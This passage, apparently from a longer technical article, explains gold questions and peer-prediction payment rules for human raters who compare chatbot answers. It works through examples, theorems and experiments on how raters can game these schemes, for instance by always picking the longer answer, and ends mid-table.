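In all these schemes, a rater who is unsure has to answer anyway. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) lets workers skip questions and pays them so that skipping is worthwhile only when they are unsure. In its example, the reward starts at 10 cents and there are three gold questions. Each right answer doubles the reward, each skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero, so a worker can earn at most 80 cents.

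If a worker is right with probability p, answering multiplies their expected reward by 2p, which raises it only when p is above 50%. To set a different threshold T, the designer multiplies the reward by 1/T for each right answer. Answering then multiplies the expected reward by p/T, which is more than 1 only if p is above T.

Shah and Zhou proved that no other rule gives workers this incentive while paying the minimum to anyone whose attempted gold answers are all wrong. The rule also pays guessers little. If the designer instead added up a fixed reward for each right answer, someone guessing between two options would average half the maximum, however many gold questions there were. Under the multiplicative rule, each extra gold question halves the guesser's average. With three gold questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the guesser averages 10 cents instead of 40. In experiments on Mechanical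 Turk with over 900 worker-task pairs, the multiplicative rule consistently improved data quality, often by a factor of two or more, for the same money or less.

When raters choose between two chatbot answers, everyone is at least 50% sure of one of them, so the rule's confidence threshold has to be above 50% for anyone to skip. Suppose it is 75%, with three gold questions. A rater who skips all three gets 42% of the maximum payment. One who reads carefully, is 80% sure each time and always answers gets 51% on average. The difference has to be large enough to make careful reading worth the effort. The designer has to check this separately, because Shah and Zhou take a worker's confidence as given and leave out the effort of acquiring it.

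This careful rater also ends up with nothing 49% of the time. With 20 gold questions, that would rise to 99%, so the rule suits short tests and raters who recognize when they don't know the answer. Skipping also leaves the designer without judgments on close calls, which they may want. Shah and Zhou offer a version with several confidence levels that would let a rater mark a verdict as doubtful instead of leaving it blank.

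### Golden questions for preference annotators

Preferences are harder to test than picture labels, because many pairs have no obvious right answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a company that pays annotators a base fee, plus a bonus if their answers to the gold questions pass a test. The company can't see how much effort each annotator chooses to make. The number of gold questions matters because annotators in the model dislike risk. If they cared only about average pay, a single check with the right bonus would be enough.

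Liu and colleagues proved that the company's loss from not seeing annotators' effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Quadrupling n cuts the loss by somewhat more than half. The loss shrinks this slowly because annotators adjust their effort to the test. When a longer test makes passing safer, a careful annotator can relax a little and still expect to pass, much like the rater above who read only half the pairs. If annotators always worked at the same level, the uncertainty about whether a good one would pass could shrink exponentially with n.

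The model implies two criteria for gold questions. Their answers should be certain, because on a pair that divides people, a thoughtful choice looks the same as a random one. They should also resemble the other questions, so that annotators treat them alike. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred. To find candidates with little effort, they run a reward model over all the pairs and keep those where it predicts people's preference with the most confidence. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model's predictions for the most confident tenth of pairs matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time. Experts can then remove any doubtful pairs.

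This method could again let raters pass by always picking the longer answer. Reward models often score longer answers higher, so the longer answer may be the correct one in the pairs they score with the most confidence. A designer can guard against this by applying the "pick the longer answer" rule to the candidate pairs and balancing the set until the rule does no better than chance.

Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants. Each annotator chose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions, and could earn a bonus worth half the base fee by getting both gold questions right. The gold questions looked like the rest for 45 annotators, while for the other 45 the same two questions contained a line identifying them as attention checks and giving the answer to select.

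| Gold questions | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, if the annotator passed | If the annotator failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like the rest | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good annotators from poor ones slightly better, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7, but with so few people this is weak evidence. Every annotator was offered the same bonus, so the experiment shows how well the questions sort people, not whether they make anyone work harder. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers.

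### When raters recognise the test

Good gold questions are expensive, so designers reuse them. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that workers who pool what they have seen can work out which questions are probably gold, because the same few recur. In simulations based on records from a real platform, such workers could ignore at least half the questions and still be accurate enough on the gold ones to keep the job.

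The incentive to read every item weakens quickly when raters can recognise the gold questions. Suppose a rater in the running example recognises half the gold questions, reads those, and judges everything else by length. With a tenth of items checked, the bonus needed to make full reading worthwhile rises from $20 to $38. No bonus is large enough if the rater recognises every gold question.

Workers who know which questions are gold may not neglect the others. When Checco and colleagues told workers which questions were gold, they spent longer on those but did no worse on the rest. However, these workers knew that the hints came from the people who had set the task, so they may have behaved better than usual.

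The usual remedy is to replace gold questions before raters learn to recognize them. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the crowd's work. Software can generate new questions more cheaply, though they have to differ enough from the old ones. Keeping the same workers for longer also helps, because each worker sees a given gold question only once and fewer newcomers need an entry test. Spot checks avoid the problem because the designer chooses which item to check after the rater has answered, but the trusted evaluator has to judge each chosen item afresh.

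### Does repeated agreement make an answer correct?

reCAPTCHA had a cheaper source of new test questions: once enough visitors agreed on a word, it became a control word. This works only if agreement is good evidence that an answer is right.

Von Ahn and Dabbish gave a guarantee of this kind for labelling games. Suppose test questions have shown that each pair of players is right at least half the time, and the game accepts a label only after n pairs have entered it. They concluded that the label is correct with probability at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is 99.9% for ten pairs, because it is wrong only if every pair was wrong, and each pair is wrong at most half the time.

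When there are only two possible answers, agreement can fail to show which is right, even if the raters are honest. If ten raters flip coins and all choose the same answer, it is still only 50% likely to be the better one. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely raters are to agree on the right answer than on the wrong one. Players who choose from thousands of words rarely make the same mistake independently. When n raters choose between two equally likely options, each with accuracy a, and all agree, the chance that they are right is aⁿ / (aⁿ + (1 − a)ⁿ). For three careful raters who are each 80% accurate, that chance is 98.5%.

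This formula still assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Three raters who always pick the longer answer will always agree and be right 60% of the time, and three hundred would be no more accurate. If half the raters read the answers and half just pick the longer one, then when three raters agree on a pair whose shorter answer is better, they are wrong 77% of the time. A designer who turned such verdicts into gold questions would often mark the longer answer as correct when it is worse, and careful raters would lose money for choosing the better one.

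reCAPTCHA was better placed, because people tend to misread a smudged word in different ways. Even so, von Ahn and colleagues had to correct for predictable typing mistakes. For comparisons of chatbot answers, a trusted evaluator should confirm an agreed verdict before it becomes a gold question.

### Comparisons with no right answer

Some comparisons can't become gold questions because an attentive rater could reasonably prefer either answer. Liu and colleagues give the example of two answers to "What is the history of the bed?" that both trace the bed from simple ancient platforms to modern adjustable models.

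Treating the majority's choice as correct would punish honest disagreement. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on each gold question, and an attentive rater has a 70% chance of siding with the majority on each. That rater would pass the 14-out-of-20 test only 61% of the time. Raters who want the bonus will learn to report what they think most people prefer, which was also a good strategy in the preference games.

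Leaving these pairs out of the gold set makes the test fairer, but it also leaves the raters' work on them unchecked. A rater can skim both answers for an obvious failure, pick at random when there isn't one, and still pass. Spot checks don't solve this, because on a matter of taste the trusted evaluator only adds another opinion. A designer who wants to reward careful judgement on these pairs can only compare a rater's report with what other raters say.

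## Scoring raters against each other when no answer is known

As in the preference games, rewarding raters for matching each other gives anyone with an unusual opinion a reason to hide it. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, use the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or mediocre. A good product pleases 85% of its buyers and a mediocre one pleases 45%, so a buyer has a 65% chance of being pleased. A disappointed buyer will conclude that the product is probably mediocre, but will still think the next buyer has a 54% chance of being pleased. If the reward is for matching the next buyer, the disappointed buyer should claim to be pleased.

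The disappointment did carry information, because it lowered the chance that the next buyer is pleased from 65% to 54%. Peer prediction rules reward raters for that kind of information instead of for the match alone. Their designers all describe them as truthful, but the word can mean three different things:

- **Equilibrium:** a rater does best by being honest if the other raters are honest.
- **Best-paid equilibrium:** honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays the raters more.
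- **Dominant strategy:** a rater does best by being honest whatever the others do.

A rule can have either of the last two properties without the other.

### Turning an opinion into a forecast

The first of these rules relies on a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their highest average score when they state the probability they actually believe. The scoring rule is strictly proper if every other forecast scores less on average. Under the quadratic rule, someone who forecasts an event with probability y scores 2y − y² if it happens and 1 − y² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is p but states y scores (p − y)² less on average than if they had stated p, so the rule is strictly proper. The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper, and its score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

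In the peer-prediction method of Miller and colleagues, raters report only their opinion. The designer converts each opinion into a forecast of another rater's report, then scores the forecast against the actual report. In the example, a report of "disappointed" becomes a forecast that the next buyer has a 54% chance of being pleased, and a report of "pleased" becomes a forecast of 71%. Under the logarithmic rule, a disappointed buyer expects about −0.69 points for reporting honestly and −0.75 for claiming to be pleased. The designer can add a constant to make every score positive without changing which report is better.

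Miller and colleagues proved that honesty is a strict equilibrium, meaning that a rater does worse by being dishonest when all the others are honest. They also proved that multiplying the scores by a large enough number makes effort worthwhile, if the other raters make an effort and are honest. The number can be large. A buyer who forms an opinion of the product averages only 0.024 points more than one who says "pleased" without trying it. If forming that opinion takes $0.40 worth of time, each point would have to be worth about $17.

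Honesty is an equilibrium here, but another equilibrium gives buyers a higher score. Honest buyers average −0.63 points. If everyone says "pleased" without trying the product, the rule gives "pleased" a 71% chance each time and every report is "pleased", so each buyer gets −0.34 points.

The method also requires the designer to know the percentages, and all the raters to believe the same ones. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, object that past ratings supply the right percentages only if people gave them honestly, in which case the designer didn't need the method.

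### Asking raters what others will say

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, lets the designer do without the percentages by asking each rater for two things: their own answer, and a prediction of how common each answer will be. In a large group, the score for the answer is

ln(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer therefore earns points if it is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the raters predicted. The prediction earns a separate score. If a share x of raters say "pleased" and the rater predicted y, it is

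x ln(y / x) + (1 − x) ln((1 − y) / (1 − x)),

which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

This rewards honesty because people who hold an opinion have some evidence that others hold it too, so they expect it to be more common than people who don't hold it do. The disappointed buyer can therefore expect the rest of the group to underestimate how many buyers are disappointed. If the product is mediocre, 55% of buyers are disappointed but the average prediction is only 37.5%, so "disappointed" earns 0.38 points. If the product is good, only 15% are disappointed but the average prediction is 31%, so the same answer loses 0.73. The disappointed buyer thinks there is a 79% chance that the product is mediocre, and so expects to gain 0.15 points by being honest and lose 0.19 by saying "pleased", even though they expect "pleased" to be the more common answer.

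With enough raters who share the same prior beliefs, giving honest answers and predictions is a strict equilibrium. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) states that it is also the highest-scoring equilibrium. But the number of raters needed depends on their prior beliefs, which the designer doesn't know. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three raters in which a satisfied rater expects −0.45 points for an honest answer and +0.30 for a false one.

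Their own version works with three or more raters, but only for questions with two answers. To score Ann, the designer starts from Ben's prediction y of the share of people who will say "yes". If Ann answers "yes", the prediction moves up by y or 1 − y, whichever is smaller, and if she answers "no", it moves down by the same amount. The quadratic rule then scores the adjusted prediction against Cara's answer, and Ann gets a second quadratic score for her own prediction. An honest answer moves Ben's prediction in the direction Ann's experience suggests. In the same three-rater case, the satisfied rater now expects 0.79 points from an honest answer and 0.66 from a false one.

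Honest reporting is again a strict equilibrium. The raters must still share the same prior beliefs, but the designer doesn't need to know them. However, honest reporting is no longer the equilibrium that pays raters the most, because, as Dasgupta and Ghosh point out, raters can earn the maximum by all giving the same answer.

*Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* drops the shared beliefs as well. Its simplest rule asks a rater for a forecast before they see the item and for their opinion afterwards. If the forecast is y and the opinion x is 1 for "good" or 0 for "bad", the quadratic rule scores the blend

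(1 − 2δ) y + 2δx

against another rater's opinion. For example, someone who has ordered a camera predicts a 59% chance that another buyer will like it. The camera disappoints them, and their belief falls to 34%. With δ set at 0.2, reporting "bad" produces a forecast of 35%, close to what they now believe, while reporting "good" produces 75%.

The designer has to choose δ without knowing the raters' beliefs. For every rater, δ must be no larger than the gap between the forecast they would make after a good experience and the one they would make after a bad experience. Witkowski and Parkes offer another rule that avoids this guess by asking for a second forecast instead of an opinion. Honesty is a strict equilibrium under both rules, and each rater can judge this from their own beliefs without knowing anyone else's. Both rules work only for questions with two possible answers, and both fail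 if the designer can't collect the first forecast before the rater sees the item.

For a choice between two items, Witkowski and Parkes suggest that the designer might skip the first forecast, because a rater who has seen neither item should say 50%. But if that forecast, y, is fixed at 50%, the score depends only on whether the two raters match. The method is then the same as plain output agreement, which has a low-effort equilibrium.

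### Subtracting the agreement that raters would reach anyway

When two raters both say "A" about a single item, the designer can't tell whether they judged it or always say "A". Several items make the difference visible, because raters who always say "A" also agree when the designer compares one rater's answer on one item with the other's answer on a different item. Dasgupta and Ghosh use this to score raters who report nothing but their own judgements:

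score = agreement on a shared item − agreement expected from other items.

The first term is 1 if the two raters agree and 0 if they don't. The second term is subtracted from the first and uses a separate set of other items for each rater. If one rater answered "A" on a share a of their set and the other on a share b of theirs, the second term is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). The simplest version needs only two raters and three items. Each set then contains one item, and a rater loses a point if their answer on the item in their set matches their partner's answer on the item in the other set.

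In the running example, suppose both raters see the same labels, A and B, and the software assigns the labels at random, so A is the better answer in half the pairs.

| First rater | Second rater | Agree on the same pair | Agree across pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | Reads carefully | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Picks the longer answer | Reads carefully | 56% | 50% | 0.06 |
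| Guesses | Reads carefully | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always says "A" | Reads carefully | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always says "A" | Always says "A" | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If the partner reads carefully, reading still beats the length rule only when a point is worth more than $3.33, as under plain agreement, because the deduction averages 0.50 whatever the first rater does. But if both raters say "A" every time, the deduction leaves them with nothing, whereas plain agreement would pay them every bonus. Some individual scores will be −1, so Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding a point to every payment.

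The score shrinks when one answer is usually right. For two raters with the same accuracy p, it averages 2(2p − 1)² × P(A) × P(B), where P(A) and P(B) are the shares of items on which each answer is correct. If A were better in 90% of pairs, careful raters would average only 0.06. Randomly assigning the labels A and B prevents this in comparisons, but this remedy isn't available for tasks such as flagging rare harmful answers.

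The deduction also removes the disappointed buyer's reason to lie. Suppose buyers rate many products like the one in the example. An honest report of "disappointed" matches another buyer's report on the same product 46% of the time and a buyer's report on some other product 35% of the time, for an average gain of 0.11. A false report of "pleased" matches those reports 54% and 65% of the time, respectively, for an average loss of 0.11.

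Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that full effort with honest reports is an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium pays raters more. The result holds even if raters differ in accuracy and change strategy from item to item. They also proved that this equilibrium becomes essentially the only one if each item has some chance, however small, of reaching a trusted rater who reports honestly and does better than guessing. The designer doesn't need to know who that rater is.

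These proofs assume that a rater who makes no effort is right only half the time, so they don't cover raters who choose by length. Two such raters agree on every pair they both rate but not across different pairs, and can outscore careful readers.

### Questions with more than two answers

Subtracting chance agreement can fail on a graded scale, where neighbouring grades tend to go together. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, describe the correlations with a table that they call the Delta matrix. Each entry is the probability that two raters give a particular pair of grades to the same item, minus the probability that they give that pair to different items. For example, raters who grade chatbot answers as poor, fair or excellent might produce this table:

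| | Poor | Fair | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poor** | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| **Fair** | +0.01 | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| **Excellent** | −0.07 | −0.05 | +0.12 |

If only exact agreement counts, honest raters' average score is the sum of the diagonal, 0.22. If both raters report "poor" whenever they think "fair", the two entries of +0.01 also count as agreement, and the average rises to 0.24. The raters therefore score higher by discarding a distinction that the designer wanted.

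Shnayder and colleagues used 325,523 grades that students on online courses had given each other's work to check how common this problem might be. Scoring raters on exact agreement is safe only if, when one rater gives a grade, a second rater becomes less likely to give any other grade. This condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

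Their correlated agreement rule gives a point for any pair of grades with a positive entry in the table, and calculates the deduction the same way. Honest raters in the example now average 0.24, and merging "poor" with "fair" no longer gains them anything.

Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee informed truthfulness, and it is a form of the best-paid equilibrium. No pair of strategies pays more than honesty, and any pair in which someone answers without judging pays strictly less. But a dishonest strategy can pay as much as honesty if it still depends on a real judgement, as merging does here. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that a rater with an honest partner strictly loses by lying if no two rows of the table, and no two columns, have the same pattern of positive and non-positive entries. The example fails this condition because "poor" and "fair" have the same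 pattern. On a five-grade scale where each grade has positive entries only for itself and its immediate neighbours, every row has a different pattern.

The designer has to know which entries are positive, but not how large they are. Shnayder and colleagues also offer a version that estimates the signs from the raters' own reports. This version needs many items, and its guarantee is only approximate for any finite number.

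### A guarantee from a fixed number of items

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a rule that needs no knowledge of the correlations and only 2C items, where C is the number of possible answers. For two answers, that means four items. The designer splits the items into two groups and counts, in each group, how often the raters gave each combination of answers. If n(AB) is the number of items on which the first rater said "A" and the second said "B", each group has the determinant

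n(AA) × n(BB) − n(AB) × n(BA),

and the payment is the product of the two determinants. With more answers, the counts form a larger table and the designer uses its determinant in the same way. A rater who always says "A" makes both n(BB) and n(BA) zero, and so earns nothing.

Earlier rules of this kind paid raters according to how much their reports revealed about each other, often using the standard measure, Shannon's mutual information. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that no fixed number of items gives an unbiased estimate of mutual information. A determinant involves only sums and products, so a few items are enough to estimate it without bias.

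Kong proved that honesty is a dominant strategy under this rule. A rater's strategy multiplies the expected determinant by a number between −1 and 1, whatever the partner does. For example, a rater who replaces half their judgements with coin flips halves each expected determinant, which cuts their expected payment to a quarter. Only honesty and consistent relabelling, such as reversing every answer, avoid a reduction. Every other strategy pays strictly less if at least one partner has informative opinions and reports them honestly. Kong also proved that no combination of strategies pays raters more than they earn when everyone is honest.

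This is the strongest of the guarantees, but it assumes that forming an opinion takes no effort. Kong acknowledges that honest effort can't be a dominant strategy once judging takes work. If the partner always says "A", the first rater is paid zero whether or not they read anything, so they have no reason to read. The proof also assumes that the items are similar a priori, that each rater uses one strategy for all of them, and that raters don't communicate.

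Four items are enough for the theorem but make the payment very erratic. In the running example, two careful raters with two pairs in each group would score zero 92% of the time, +1 about 6% of the time and −1 about 2% of the time, for an average of only 0.03. A designer would want many more items. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) studies how quickly the variance of such rules falls as items are added.

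### When pay is not proportional to the score

The guarantees so far concern average scores, so they apply to raters who value every extra point equally. Many payment schemes don't reward every point equally. A worker who gets a bonus for reaching a pass mark cares about the chance of reaching it, and a student may care only about the letter grade. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues show in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) that the familiar rules can reward dishonesty in such cases.

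The peer truth serum awards a rater 1/R points for matching a partner's answer, where R is the share of raters who normally give that answer. Suppose raters call 10% of chatbot answers harmful, and when one rater does so, the partner agrees 70% of the time. A match on "harmful" earns 10 points and a match on "harmless" earns 1.1. An honest rater averages 1.67 points per item, while one who calls everything harmful averages 1. But the honest rater earns 10 points on only 7% of items, compared with 10% for the rater who calls everything harmful. If the bonus goes only to someone who gets the top score on a single item, calling everything harmful is the better strategy.

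Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger property, stochastically dominant truthfulness. If the partner is honest, an honest rater must have at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as a rater using any other strategy. Honesty is then the best choice for any rater who prefers higher scores, however they value the difference. This still only makes honesty an equilibrium, and doesn't rule out another equilibrium with higher scores.

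Any truthful rule with a highest and lowest possible score can meet this standard if the designer converts the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. Miller and colleagues had already suggested such lotteries for raters who dislike risk. But whether a rater wins is weak evidence of how well they worked. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives scores from −1 to 1, so a careful rater's score of 0.18 becomes a 59% chance of the prize, while a rater who always answers "A" scores 0 and has a 50% chance.

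Zhang and colleagues measure this loss using sensitivity, how much the average score rises with effort divided by the score's standard deviation. They recover some of the lost sensitivity by splitting the items into groups, running a separate lottery for each group and averaging the results. A careful rater then wins about 59% of many small prizes, which is easier to distinguish from 50%.

For questions with two answers, they also propose a rule called enforced agreement. The designer fixes in advance how many times each answer should appear. If a rater gives one answer too often, the software flips randomly chosen reports of that answer until the counts match the target, then scores the rater on how often they agree with a partner. Suppose the target is ten "A"s in twenty pairs. A rater who says "A" every time has ten of those reports flipped at random, and matches a careful partner only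 half the time, no better than guessing. An honest rater who happens to say "A" twelve times has two genuine judgements flipped, which slightly reduces accuracy.

With two possible answers, enforced agreement has the stronger property whenever raters' opinions are positively correlated. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it was more sensitive in most settings than the other rules with that property, even when the designer set the target at half and half. With more than two answers, it guarantees only that honesty gives the best average score. The most sensitive option they found for that case was the peer truth serum with a lottery for each group of items, which requires the designer to know how common each answer is.

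## Why raters scored against each other may stop judging

Peer prediction usually has several equilibria, and a proof that honesty is one of them doesn't show that people will choose it. Miller and colleagues expected that they would, because raters often can't communicate and many prefer to tell the truth. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this in the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction rule.

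### The clown and the candy

Players on Mechanical Turk read a story about children trick-or-treating. The children visit one of two equally likely houses without knowing which. At one house 20% of the candy is M&M's and the rest is gummy bears, and at the other 70% is M&M's. Each child secretly receives one piece. A clown then asks every child which kind they got and pays each child based on what all of them claim. The candy stands for a rater's opinion and the clown for the designer. The instructions explained that players could claim either kind and that the clown couldn't check, because Mechanical Turk workers tend to assume that a false answer will get their work rejected.

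In all, 1,988 people played 861 games. In four versions of the game, groups of three or four stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each player received $1.00 plus their average reward per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. The payments followed a rule by Jurca and Faltings that generalises the method of Miller and colleagues, and honesty was an equilibrium in all four versions.

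| Version | Pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games ending with the same claim from all | Games ending honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% (M&M's) | About 5% |
| 2. Both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% (gummy bears) | Under 4% |
| 3. Making the same claim is not an equilibrium | $0.91 | $0.80 | – | None |
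| 4. Making the same claim pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% (M&M's) | None |

In the first version, the rule compared each player's claim with that of one partner chosen at random. If both claimed M&M's, each earned $1.50. If both claimed gummy bears, each earned $1.20. If their claims differed, each earned $0.10 or $0.30. At the start, everyone claimed M&M's in 8% of games, whatever candy they had received. By the end, this happened in about 46% of games. A third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to doing so.

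The second version paid $1.50 for either match, so that neither false claim would stand out as the one to agree on. This helped at first, when about 32% of players began honestly, compared with 16% in the first version. But gummy bears were slightly more common overall (55% of the candy), and that was enough for players to coordinate on reporting gummy bears. Players said in the exit survey that they did this deliberately.

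In a fifth version, people were paid $0.90 a round whatever they claimed. Two thirds of them told the truth in every round, compared with about 15% who stayed honest in the first version. The gap is large, though the comparison isn't entirely clean, because the people in the fifth version also played alone and saw nobody else's claims. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes no more effort than the alternatives.

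### Why removing the bad equilibria did not restore honesty

The first two versions had a known limitation. Shnayder and colleagues note that Jurca and Faltings proved in 2005 that when two raters answer a single two-option question, any rule that asks only for a report and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. The third and fourth versions compared each player with three others, which gives the designer more freedom in choosing a rule.

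In the third version, four players who all make the same claim get $0.80 each, and any one of them can get $0.90 by switching. In the fourth, making the same claim is still an equilibrium but pays almost nothing. As intended, players rarely settled on a single claim in the fourth version, and fewer than 5% of games in the third settled on the remaining fixed pattern, in which three players always claim one kind and the fourth always claims the other. However, no game in either version ended with everyone honest.

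The payments explain much of this. Honesty is the best reply to honest partners, but removing a bad equilibrium doesn't make partners honest. In the third version, a player with three honest partners earns about $0.91 for a true claim and $0.74 for a false one. If the partners claim at random, either claim earns $0.81. More than half of the players in this version used a strategy close to random, perhaps because they couldn't work out from the complicated payment table which strategy paid best.

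In the fourth version, the reward for honesty was small from the start. A player who receives a gummy bear and has three honest partners can expect $0.39 for reporting it and $0.37 for claiming M&M's. If just one of the partners always claims M&M's, the false claim pays more, $0.59 against $0.51. By the end, 26% of players were always claiming M&M's. The group averaged $0.57 a round with this mix of strategies, compared with $0.50 if everyone had been honest.

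Players in the experiment knew their candy without doing any work, so honesty took no effort. Paid annotators may have to read two long answers before they have an honest opinion, and a flat fee gives them no reason to read. So the finding that two thirds of players told the truth for flat pay is evidence about honesty but tells us very little about effort. The same few players also stayed together for many rounds, which gave them time to learn each other's habits. Gao and colleagues suggest rematching players every round, and a designer can also hide other raters' reports.

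### Experiments with better results

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 rules of this kind and the experiments on them. Lehmann finds the evidence sparse and generally weak, and advises against relying on the rules in science, policy or business for now.

Some results look good at first sight. Gao and colleagues report that in one anonymous survey, psychologists scored with the Bayesian truth serum admitted to questionable research practices more often than a control group did. Shaw, Horton and Chen tested several incentives on untrained people who judged the quality of content. According to Lehmann, the truth-serum treatment produced more accurate reports than a proper scoring rule did.

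In both cases, however, the researchers told people that honest answers would earn the most, without showing them how the scoring worked. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, and points out that it would work equally well with any formula, or none, as long as people believed the promise. These experiments are decent evidence that such a promise makes answers somewhat more honest, but they leave the truth serum itself largely untested. Honesty also earns the most only if the other raters are honest and the rule's assumptions hold, so raters who do the same task every week may eventually notice that the promise isn't strictly true.

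A few trials come closer to testing the scores. Weaver and Prelec asked people which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. In one experiment, they dropped the promise and showed people their truth-serum score after each answer. People claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on. Lehmann counts this as weak evidence for the rule. In two trials of the peer truth serum, one in a class where students graded each other and one with paid online workers, researchers explained the rule's basic features and found small but significant improvements.

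The most useful test for designers of annotation tasks came after that review, in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025). Its rule can be explained in full. Someone who answers "yes" receives the share of people who answer "yes" minus the share expected beforehand, and someone who answers "no" receives the negative of that amount. An honest "yes" is a reasonable bet because someone who has had the experience being asked about has some reason to think it is more common than expected.

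In their first experiment, an informed judgement took effort. For each of ten pairs of boxes, 210 participants picked the box they thought was the real one. In one pair, the two boxes held 120 yellow and 80 blue balls between them, and the left box had more of the yellow ones. Participants could pick blindly, or they could first count the zeros in a grid of digits and then see one ball drawn from the real box. One group received a flat fee, another won £0.20 for each right pick and lost £0.20 for each wrong one, and a third received peer-betting bonuses. Compared with flat pay, accuracy pay made participants 23 percentage points more likely to do the counting. Peer betting made them 14 to 16 points more likely, about two thirds of that effect, without using the right answer. Most people who saw a ball then picked the box that its colour made more likely.

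This is evidence that people will work for a reward that depends only on other people's reports. It also shows that they don't always look for a better-paid equilibrium. In the example pair, the expected share for the right-hand box was 40%. If nearly everyone had picked it, each would have earned almost £0.60, roughly three times what a correct pick earned on average when everyone was honest. But each person was scored against everyone else in the treatment, not against the same two or three partners 20 times. Participants who skipped the counting also had no way to know which box was real.

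In the second experiment, students in the UK reported whether they had been in situations that broke Covid-19 safety guidance during the pandemic, such as standing too close to someone in a queue. With peer betting, the share of answers admitting to at least one such occasion was 8 to 11 percentage points higher than with a flat fee. Questions about two or more occasions showed no clear difference. Baillon and colleagues take the extra admissions as a sign of honesty, which is plausible because people rarely invent embarrassing behaviour. But the bonus compared each week's answers with the previous week's, so a respondent who expected the bonus itself to draw out more admissions could profit by admitting to something whether or not it had happened.

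### When a shortcut pays better than judgement

In the running example, two careful readers average 0.18 points under the multi-task rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh. Suppose instead that everyone picks the longer answer, which they can all spot without reading. They then agree on every pair they share. Because the labels A and B are random, one rater's answer on one pair matches another's answer on a different pair half the time, so the score is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. That is nearly three times what careful readers get, and nobody has spent $0.40 on reading. The rule deducts matches between different pairs to catch raters whose reports never change, but it misses this strategy because the label of the longer answer changes from pair to pair just as the label of the better one does. Even readers who were right every time would score only 0.50, and they would still have paid for the reading time.

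Other rules have the same weakness. Kong's determinant rule, with two pairs in each of its two groups, pays careful readers 0.03 on average and length-followers 0.25. The enforced agreement rule of Zhang and colleagues doesn't fix the problem either, because length-followers already split their reports about evenly between A and B, so the software flips few of them.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that this problem is general. It considers every rule that pays raters based only on their reports, works for any group of three or more, and doesn't require the designer to know beforehand how honest reports are correlated. It proves that no such rule can guarantee that honest effort is the best-paid equilibrium when raters also share a signal that takes little effort to get.

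Suppose a rule pays raters more when their reports show the correlations produced by careful judgement than when they show those produced by a particular shortcut. Now suppose the two patterns are swapped in a second task, so that the shortcut produces the correlations that careful judgement produced in the first. The rule depends only on the reports, so in the second task it pays more for the shortcut. A designer who doesn't know the patterns can't tell which of these tasks the raters are doing. If careful judgement takes effort, the result is stronger. In a task where both patterns are the same, the rule pays the same for both, and every rater prefers the shortcut because it takes no effort.

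The theorem proves that such tasks exist, not that every task is one of them. Raters disagree about how some shortcuts apply. Suppose they choose the answer that sounds more confident, and two raters agree on which one that is only 60% of the time. They score 0.10, and careful readers, who score 0.18, do better as long as a point is worth more than $5.00. Length is a harder case because raters all agree on which answer is longer.

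### Spot checks work better without peer prediction

The theorem doesn't apply if a trusted evaluator checks some of the items, because pay then no longer depends on reports alone. For the unchecked items, the designer can either pay a flat amount or use peer prediction, which gives raters some incentive on every item. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compared the two schemes and found that the one with flat pay needs less checking.

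To see why, suppose that in the running example a rater's score on a checked item is their accuracy minus 0.5, and the evaluator is always right.

| | Checked item | Unchecked item, peer prediction | Unchecked item, flat pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads carefully | 0.30 | 0.18 | Same for both |
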